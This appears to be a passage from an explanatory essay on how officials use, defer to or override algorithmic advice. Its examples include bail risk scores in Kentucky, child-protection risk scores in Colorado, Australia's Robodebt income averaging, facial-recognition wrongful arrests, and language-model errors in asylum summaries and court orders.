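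Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training may have helped, but say their data cannot prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets were also 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the public. Participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict errors once the analysis accounted for whether they were cadets or members of the public.

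As in the Netherlands, the label made little difference: neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Justified trust differs from bias partly because it responds to evidence of reliability. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

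The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 45.1 per cent of the public's rounds and 44.4 per cent of the cadets', and concludes that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures probably do not measure aversion, because the paper counts participants as rejecting advice whenever they did not switch answers, even if their first answer already matched the advice. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so if the figures did measure aversion, participants would have rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten.

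The count appears to include these people, judging by the number of rounds. The 702 people each played five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions provided AI advice, so one would expect about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The paper analyses 1,592, so it does not appear to have excluded the rounds where the participant and the AI agreed.

Rejecting correct output can be disastrous. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

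### What short invented cases leave out

The Dutch studies are vignette experiments, in which people decide a short invented case. This method is good at isolating a single cause because researchers can show two groups descriptions of a teacher that differ only in the surname, whereas real teachers with different surnames also differ in other ways. But a vignette leaves out much of what might make an official stop checking the machine's advice.

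The Dutch studies leave out the search for evidence. The school-board participants saw the score and the written assessment side by side in one small table, so they could spot the conflict without effort. The studies therefore test whether people believe an algorithm over a personnel officer, but not whether a referee with forty rulings due by Friday would read as far as the employer's letter on page 140.

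As a different safeguard, participants in the aircraft task committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a referee who opens a case to a finished draft may never form an independent view. The task also could not be used to measure omission errors, because participants never had to notice a problem that the AI had failed to mention.

The experiments also don't reproduce routine use. Participants who make one decision, or a dozen, don't see the months of correct output that teach people to stop checking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc make this point about their own results. The earlier studies that found automation bias came from fields where people used reliable automation every day, and the two researchers expect that deference could grow as officials gain experience with good systems.

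Finally, participants' answers have few real consequences. No supervisor asks them why they overrode the score, and no teacher loses her job. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Real officials might read more carefully because a person's income is at stake, or they might override the score less often because they would have to defend that decision if something went wrong.

### Language models in courts and clinics

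Field experiments avoid many of these problems because they study real work. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest one on judges, randomised 1,559 judges in 118 courts in Pakistan. The research team built JudgeGPT, a language-model assistant for the country's trial courts. One group of judges received JudgeGPT with training on how to use it, another received it with a general course on technology and law, and a third took only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT were more likely to adopt it.

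Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Only about a quarter of the judges had ever used a large language model. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that, with the assistant and suitable training, the number of cases resolved rose by 6.3 per cent with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.

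Random assignment makes this strong evidence that such a tool can help real courts resolve more cases. It is weaker evidence about the quality of judges' decisions, because a judge can resolve more cases by finding the law faster or by reading the file less carefully, and the number of resolved cases would rise either way. Average quality could also stay the same while errors increased in one unusual type of case.

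Human reviewers working without AI do not always set a high standard. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgment, which is a ruling for the creditor because the debtor did not respond. Nobody contests the evidence in such cases, so the court's own review is the main protection against a bad claim. Four per cent of the cases had defects so serious that the court should have refused judgment. Ten per cent contained inconsistencies that called for a smaller award, and 32 per cent contained errors that needed correcting before judgment.

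The researchers then tested an AI assistant that cited the documents behind its answers. For legal requirements that involved searching through many documents, it reduced users' errors by as much as 62 per cent and their time by as much as 34 per cent. The average reductions were smaller, but these results concern the kind of checking that overloaded courts do badly.

Citations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment with 46 physicians in which a language model raised accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted the model's answer 64 per cent of the time when it was right, but those who started with the right answer gave it up about 35 per cent of the time when the model was wrong.

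Those averages combine advice with and without a supporting citation, which had very different effects. Physicians adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 34 per cent when it did not. But citations also lowered their resistance to incorrect advice, from 92 per cent to 35 per cent. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, such as plausibility, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. Still, the physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to trust an answer even when it was wrong.

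## Judges and child-protection workers given risk scores

American courts and child-protection agencies have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study how officials used them in real cases. Studies differ on how closely officials follow the scores, partly because officials received them in very different ways. A Kentucky judge setting bail might hear the score as a single word over the telephone, while in one Colorado county about five social workers met and debated a numerical score.

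### From twelve questions to a bail decision

After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant before trial. The judge can require money bail, a sum the defendant must post before leaving jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, a Kentucky man who could not post $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again after release. Supporters hope that judges who see the score will release more people without an increase in missed hearings or crime.

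Kentucky has used such scores since 1976. For the version that took effect in March 2011, court staff fitted a statistical model to the state's past cases and turned the results into twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth some points. Suppose police arrest a man for shoplifting. He has lived in the area for only six months (2 points), nobody can verify that he has enough to live on (1), and he has an old misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). His total is 7, and another pending case would add 7 points, bringing it to 14. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high.

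*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how a court officer interviewed the defendant, calculated a risk score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer described the defendant and the alleged offence and could mention the risk level, but not the points behind it. Both 7 and 13 points counted as "moderate", while 14 counted as "high". The judge then decided within a few minutes.

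### What Kentucky's judges did with the advice

Until June 2011, judges in these calls could choose whether to consider the risk level, which came with no recommendation. A new state law then required them to consider it and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The formula stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. About 90 per cent of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation, although judges had previously chosen no money bail in only 32 per cent of cases.

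Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Some of that rise could have come from judges hearing risk levels for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases, and that the advice alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off for high risk. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low risk without a formula.

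Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge whose released defendant committed a crime could now point to the legislature. The results fit that account. They would also fit judges who read the new law as a statement of what the state wanted and went along with it. Either way, this is weak evidence of deference to a machine, since the judges already had the machine's prediction and changed their behaviour when lawmakers attached advice to it. (Immigration officers likewise released far fewer people once their software stopped recommending release, though its predictions changed at the same time.)

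Judges also often disregarded the advice. Even after the rise, they required money or ordered detention for roughly half the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without bail. To do so, they only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

In slides presenting the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same assessed risk. The Intercept (2020) reported a similar 2019 finding about moderate scores and noted that overrides received little oversight. The gap does not by itself measure prejudice, because judges also hear about the alleged offence, which can differ between defendants with the same risk level.

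By 2016, more than half of the initial gain had disappeared, according to The Intercept's account of research by the law professor Megan Stevenson. Her article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* was one of the first to examine what these tools do in practice. According to a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The reform had little or no effect on incarceration, and judges differed widely in how closely they followed the recommendations.

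These findings conflict less with Albright's than they appear to. Albright's data end in June 2013 and concern the first bail decision. Some defendants would have paid money bail and gone home, so dropping the requirement for them makes the decision more lenient without reducing the number of people in jail.

A randomised trial avoids the problem of comparing different years. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published one in 2023 from Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that adds up weights for nine risk factors and is used in more than 40 counties. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) lists the trial among studies in which tools had uneven, modest or statistically insignificant effects. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) notes that the trial evaluated only one judge.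 Given how much judges varied in Kentucky, one judge's response is a poor guide to how others would respond.

Judges take some risk scores into account. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges in felony cases gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

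Whether judges should follow the scores more closely depends on how good their overrides are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges would have done about as well by choosing at random which recommendations to reject. The judges did take the algorithm's advice into account, since Angelova and colleagues showed in a 2022 draft that release rates dropped at the score where the advice changed.

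This is the strongest evidence in the bail research for deferring to a tool. Albright cites a well-known 2018 simulation that also supports deferring, in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce the jail population by 42 per cent with no increase in crime.

Both results depend on outcomes that nobody observed. If a judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back to court. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to deal with this gap, but the answer remains an estimate.

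The choice of outcome can also be criticized. Kentucky's score counts both a missed hearing and a new arrest as misconduct. A judge who releases people likely to forget a court date, and jails those who might hurt someone, could look inaccurate on a measure that treats the two events as equal. Arrests also depend on where police patrol, so an algorithm that predicts arrests well may partly be predicting patrol patterns. On the other hand, bail law limits what judges may consider. A sentencing judge can properly be more lenient with a nineteen-year-old for reasons unrelated to risk, but a bail judge is supposed to consider court attendance and public safety, which the score tries to predict.

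The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues link the value of overrides to private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. A rule forbidding all overrides would improve decisions on average, but it would also prevent those judges from using that information to correct the algorithm.

### Inside the caseworkers' meetings

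Child-protection workers usually have a lot of private information. When a teacher or nurse reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team meets to decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or take no further action ("screen out"). Eiermann and colleagues obtained verbatim transcripts of these meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. For some of the reports, chosen as part of a randomised trial, the team could see a risk score from 1 to 20.

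The score predicted how likely the county was to remove the child from home within two years. The model used 460 items from child-welfare and benefit records, but it had no information about the report the team was discussing. Workers went through the family's history and the new report, talked it over and reached a view before they opened the score. The whole process took about 12 minutes on average.

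When the score matched their own judgment, the workers said so and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. "That's a very neutral number for me," one worker said of a 12, and another called such scores useless. Part of the trouble was that the score ranks children in twenty bands, so a 12 looks like a moderate chance of removal even though most children who come to an agency's attention never enter foster care. In Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal, and even those with a 20 had only a 35 per cent chance. The screen displayed these percentages, but the workers discussed only the score.

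Workers discussed surprising scores the most, and nearly all of that discussion was about what was wrong with the tool. They said that it gave too much weight to old history or to things like parental drinking, or that it had no information about a new stepfather or a counsellor already working with the family. Some of these explanations were sound. A child with a fresh injury and no history could easily get a score of 1, because the model had no data on the injury. Other explanations were guesses by workers who had received three hours of training and in some cases had not read the materials. They expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use those records.

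The pattern is close to selective adherence. Eiermann and colleagues found no case where a worker questioned a score that agreed with the team, although the model doesn't use the current report in those cases either. High scores changed only two decisions, both towards intervention. A score of 16 led one team to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that it had been about to close, and a score of 20 led another to raise a sexual abuse allegation with colleagues who already had a case open on the child.

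The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. Still, they show officials giving their reasons as they decide, which outcome data cannot. Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical relationship between the scores and the decisions to investigate. That result is weaker evidence that teams disregarded the scores than it seems, because a team could respond to a high score by examining the file more closely and then reasonably decide either way.

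### When the score itself was wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing hotline staff a similar score in 2016. The county later discovered that a glitch had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so staff had sometimes seen wrong scores. This created a natural test of whether staff could tell when a score was wrong.

After the county introduced the tool, staff decisions moved closer to its assessments, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. People whose trust in a tool is justified should behave this way, and the staff did so without knowing that there was a glitch. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a score that clashed with both stood out. However, many of the errors were mild, and staff were still some way from catching every wrong score.

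The same analysis found much smaller racial and economic disparities in the decisions people made with the tool than the algorithm alone would have produced. Researchers disagree about whether the tool reduced racial disparities compared with earlier practice. This analysis found no change, but *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) summarises another study of the county that found smaller gaps between Black and white children in screening, case openings and removals.

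### A randomised trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in another large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomised families so that teams could see the score for only some of the 4,681 children. Using the score was voluntary, and according to their notes, teams looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could. The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which neither the agency nor the tool's developers controlled.

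In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose teams had access to the score did better on a "harm index" that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The difference was small, at 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but even children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial, presumably among those in most danger, scored only 0.46 standard deviations worse than other children. Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13 (p = 0.068).

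Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment, because children also break arms in loving homes. The most direct measure, visits in which the hospital recorded maltreatment, fell by 16 per cent, but such visits were so rare that the fall could easily be due to chance. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. A plain count of the relevant visits fell by 13 per cent, with a p-value of 0.100. Other ways of building the index gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on one formula, but its statistical significance is borderline.

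Hospital visits as a whole did not fall significantly, so there is little evidence that parents started avoiding hospitals. But the agency's own figures showed no detectable change in repeat hotline reports or removals to foster care, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. Grimon and Mills argue that repeat reports are a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to be watching a family. Allegheny County's experience gives some support to this. Its human services department stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

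Children appear to have benefited from the score, although the teams did not simply follow it. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of children with or without the score, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it, but they chose different children. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent otherwise. The children teams did not investigate also came to somewhat less harm, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's past let workers give more attention to its current situation.

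The trial is good evidence for giving workers a score but poor evidence for requiring them to follow it, because the law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. The researchers instead estimated the results for such a group, using assumptions generous to the algorithm. Teams with the tool did slightly better on harm than the estimate for the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimates show more clearly that the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided workers did.

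The paper's findings about inequality are less certain. Access to the score roughly halved the gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children, but these reductions are not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result because of a software problem. When teams could not see the score, they investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with below-median scores. This gap disappeared when teams could see the score, but the study included only 170 Black children.

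A newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, with different results. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened. However, Grimon and Mills consider repeat reports a noisy measure, and did not find a change in them in their own trial. Reports may also have fallen because neighbours who might have phoned the hotline no longer see children who are in foster care. Both trials suggest that scores can help, but neither confirms the other's main result.

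Elsewhere the effects look smaller. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county in the western United States whose software could display the score only in morning meetings. They report modest effects that faded with time, mainly fewer investigations of low-risk children. Their evidence is shaky because they could not tell morning from afternoon meetings before the tool arrived, and in one passage they describe investigations of low-risk children as rising. Vaithianathan also leads the team that developed the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial. In a study of 121 counties, *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 per cent. This could mean less maltreatment or fewer official findings of it.

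### Why some officials follow and others do not

Three of these settings differ in several ways that could affect how much weight a tool carries.

| Setting | What officials received | Time | Who decided | To disagree, they had to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail after June 2011 | A risk level, with advice to set no money bail if it was low or moderate | A few minutes | One judge | Give a brief reason |
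| Douglas County | A score, after a first discussion | About 12 minutes | A team, by consensus | Do nothing formal |
| Grimon and Mills's county | A score, before the team deliberated | 15 minutes or more in a quarter of cases | About five people, unanimously | Do nothing formal |

Because the differences occur together, the comparison cannot show which one matters most. The Kentucky case best isolates the effect of a recommendation, because the advice changed while the prediction stayed the same. An official who departs from a recommended decision does so visibly, but a team can ignore a score of 12 out of 20 without feeling that it has overruled anybody, because the score does not specify a decision.

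Differences in what else officials knew probably explain much of the rest. Workers in both Colorado counties knew that the model lacked the current report, so they had a specific reason to discount its scores and a good idea of when to do so. The Kentucky judge had only a stranger's summary over the telephone. An official with no other information can only accept the tool's output or guess, though officials who have it may still use it badly, as the bail judges' overrides show.

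Time seems to help officials use a score, whether or not they agree with it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Nobody assigned those discussions at random, and harder cases leave more room for improvement, so discussion time may not explain the result. The evidence that colleagues help is weaker. Larger teams did not produce detectably greater reductions in harm, and in Douglas County discussion mostly helped workers find reasons to keep the decision they had already made. Whether a team forms a view before seeing the score may matter more than the team's size. Doing so protects the team from being led by the score, but also gives it a view to defend.

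Having to justify disagreement with the system can make officials more lenient or more cautious. In Kentucky, the recommendation made it easier for judges to defend releasing people, the choice most likely to get them in trouble. A high score makes leniency harder to defend. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score", even though the county's rules left the choice to the team.

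Allegheny County goes further by making investigation the default for families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimated what a similar rule would have added in their county. When teams lacked the score, the children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate had average harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm, so forcing an investigation might have helped. When teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1. These teams had already found many of the children whom the rule would have caught.

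## Why facts from machines are checked less

Douglas County's child-protection workers questioned surprising risk scores because they knew that a score was only a prediction. A referee who reads that Ruth earned $600 has less reason to question the amount, because somebody seems to have established it already. The referee is left to decide what follows from it.

### Advice and facts

An official who receives a recommendation has to accept or reject it. If the software displays "Disqualify and recover the overpayment", Ruth's referee knows that signing means agreeing. But if it displays a figure of $600 beside the second fortnight, the referee may not notice that there is anything to agree with, and will move on to whether Ruth concealed the money.

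This can mislead people who count overrides. Suppose the referee accepts the $600 but rejects the recommended penalty, thinking Ruth misread the form. The agency would record an override, which looks like independent judgement, yet Ruth would still have to repay benefit she was entitled to.

The evidence that officials check facts from machines less than advice is indirect, because none of the experiments described so far presented the same output to one group as advice and to another as a fact. Virtually all the airline pilots acted on the false engine-fire report, whereas only about one in ten Dutch citizens followed the algorithm's low score for a teacher. This difference fits the claim but is only suggestive, because the pilots also had less time and more to fear from doing nothing. The main reasons to accept the claim are what checking a fact involves and the cases in which officials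 did not check.

### What checking a figure involves

A figure on a screen seldom shows how it was calculated. Ruth's employer reported $3,900 for the quarter and the software divided it, but the referee sees only the result, displayed the same way as a figure that a clerk had copied from a payslip. Asking for the working may not help. *The Automated Welfare State* (Carney, 2023) reports that printouts from the debt calculators at Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, are full of acronyms because the designers had in mind the staff who enter the data, not the people who read the results. Internal reviewers were short of time, often concentrated on basic matters such as whether the claimant was part of a couple, and had little chance of spotting less obvious errors.

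An official can accept a figure immediately, but checking it may mean writing to a former employer and waiting weeks for payslips. Examining the software costs far more. Citron pointed out that an expert witness could show a hearing officer how a program had reached its answer, but thought American courts were unlikely to require one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh the benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost, and an expert is very expensive for one person's hearing. The expense is easier to justify when the same fault affects many people. If an expert charges $50,000 and each false debt is $5,000, the expert costs ten times what any one claimant stands to lose, but the expense is worthwhile once the findings clear more than ten claimants.

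No one can cross-examine a database, either. Ruth's referee could call her employer as a witness, but the employer would truthfully confirm the $3,900, because the error arose later, when the software divided that figure. The programmer who could explain that step will not be at the hearing.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Employers reported totals for longer periods, often the whole year, so the software spread each total evenly over the dates the employer had given.

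Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the next 13, correctly declaring no income. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To see the debt this average creates, assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| | Actual income | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit due on the average | Apparent overpayment |
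|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fortnight in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | – | – |
| Each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 | A$450 |

Thirteen overpayments of A$450 make a debt of A$5,850, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing it to A$6,435. Mia actually owes nothing. The average also understates her income while she was working, but this does not reduce the debt because she claimed no benefit in those fortnights.

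The annual figure of A$26,000 was accurate, which may have made the fortnightly average of A$1,000 look reliable. Averaging also works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It would have worked for Mia too if her employer had reported the dates of her job, but employers only had to report the financial year.

The department had evidence before the scheme began that it should not treat an average as proof of a debt. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. That percentage includes differences of any size, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing.

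### From a reason to ask to a finding

For years before Robodebt, the department had matched its records against tax data, but it had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files and contacted the recipients. If that did not settle the matter, they required the employer to provide pay details. They seldom averaged a recipient's income, and often had the recipient's agreement when they did.

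A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme. Its overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), identifies the status of the tax data as the main change under Robodebt. The department had previously used the data as a flag. The data were no better under Robodebt, but the department now treated them as the primary source of information about earnings and could raise a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed them.

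Recipients therefore had to disprove the average. The department asked them about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and sent them to addresses that could be years out of date. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some people logged in and confirmed their income for the year, which was correct, without any warning that the software would average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system.

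Automation does not fully explain the error. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when a recipient did not reply. Using staff made little difference once the department had decided that the average was good enough evidence.

Carney contrasts this with a Swedish student welfare programme where case officers explained income discrepancies and gave students an immediate chance to correct wrong information.

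### What officials thought of the average

Some senior officials defended the figure. The New Daily's *Senior official admits 'flawed assumptions' underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports a view within the department that staff could rely on tax data when they could not reach an employer. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews in 2017, conceded to the Royal Commission that this was a flawed assumption "in hindsight". Another official, Jason McNamara, rejected the commissioner's description of the average as "a guess" and insisted on "an estimate", according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022). Recipients saw only a dollar amount in the debt notice, with neither word to indicate that it was uncertain.

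A third official, Karen Harfield, accepted that the department had taken no reasonable steps to investigate when recipients gave it no further information (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). The department therefore treated silence as confirmation of the average, even though a person who had moved house might never have received the letter.

Many frontline staff were not fooled. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in February 2017 to dispute an official statement that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The Canberra Times reports that she met senior officials and retired that July, convinced that they would change nothing. *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, 2026) reports that another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the government over alleged mistreatment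 after she raised concerns.

Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that caseworkers have automation bias. It is much better evidence for the institutional claim, because the department raised a debt against anyone who failed to disprove the averaged income figure, even when a caseworker privately doubted it.

Some of the people who might have stopped the scheme did not know how the department produced its figures. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said that the way the department assessed income would not change. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one former official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being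 prepared, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the data for the Royal Commission, also found the method hard to believe. He told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*) that in 2017 he had thought, "they can't possibly have done that".

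Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals did check how debts had been calculated. Carney, who sat on it for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that an average was not enough evidence of a debt and that recipients did not have to supply payslips. The department followed these rulings in the individual cases and did not appeal, but it kept using averages to calculate debts. By Carney's account, tribunals corrected only one in 2,000 errors in robodebts.

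The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language on their websites and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. Publication would have been an unusually effective safeguard for Robodebt, which estimated fortnightly income by dividing a year's pay by 26. Anyone who has had an irregular job can see that this is wrong, because their pay changes from one fortnight to the next.

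### The cost of the scheme

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had already promised to refund that money and withdraw the debts before the court approved a further settlement of A$112 million. Some recipients had received too much benefit, so these totals do not measure how much people were overcharged. The claims against those recipients were still unlawful because the department had no adequate proof of the amount.

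Many people described shame at being accused of cheating, and severe anxiety. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the Royal Commission, which was confident that there had been other such deaths. The government had budgeted to save A$4.772 billion. According to estimates in the Attorney-General's Department summary, it saved about A$406 million and spent about A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up.

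### Face matches that became identifications

Police can make a similar mistake with facial recognition. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and lists the faces that look most like the suspect's. Many programs produce this list even if the culprit's photograph is not in the database, so a detective can receive the name of someone who only resembles the culprit.

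When police search a large database for a culprit's face, a strong match is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the database holds photographs of 10 million people, and one innocent person in a million looks enough like the culprit to count as a strong match. The search will find about ten innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database, each strong match has about a one in eleven chance of being the culprit, before police consider other evidence.

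After facial recognition software finds a match, police commonly put that person in a photo line-up and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. This adds less evidence than it appears to, because the software chose the person for looking like the culprit, and an honest witness may well choose the same face for the same reason. An alibi, a fingerprint or a phone record would be a better check, since none of them depends on the suspect's appearance.

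Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 followed this pattern. Police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). A facial-recognition search using a blurry frame from a video led them to Williams's driving-licence photograph. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. The contractor chose Williams, and police arrested him outside his home and held him overnight. The document reporting the match carried a warning in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification. In 2024, Detroit settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer make arrests based solely on a facial-recognition result.

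*Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation, found that such shortcuts also happened outside Detroit. Of the 23 police departments whose records it examined, 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match". The newspaper identified at least eight wrongful arrests, and concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of these suspects before arresting them through basic checks, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. In one case, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant.

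Eight wrongful arrests show that a written warning may not be enough to stop an officer from treating a lead as a fact. They do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police have run or how many mistakes never came to light. Police may also have checked other matches properly and cleared many innocent people.

### When a language model describes the file

Robodebt's software at least applied one rule to everybody. A language model can make a different mistake in each file.

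In *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the UK Home Office described a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. The Home Office removed these summaries from the trial.

In the trial, someone else removed the faulty summaries for the caseworkers. In ordinary use, caseworkers would have to find them by comparing each summary with its transcript. If that takes more than 23 minutes, it uses up the time saved. References let a caseworker look up the passage behind a statement in the summary, but they don't help with anything the summary leaves out. If a woman tells the interviewer that soldiers came to her house twice and the summary mentions only one visit, she may seem to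 have invented the second when she describes it at her appeal. The caseworker who relied on the summary would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

Judges have also issued rulings that contained a language model's errors. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) cites orders from two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, whose staff had used generative AI. The orders misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and referred to people who had no part in the case. Both judges withdrew their orders in July 2025. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual checks.

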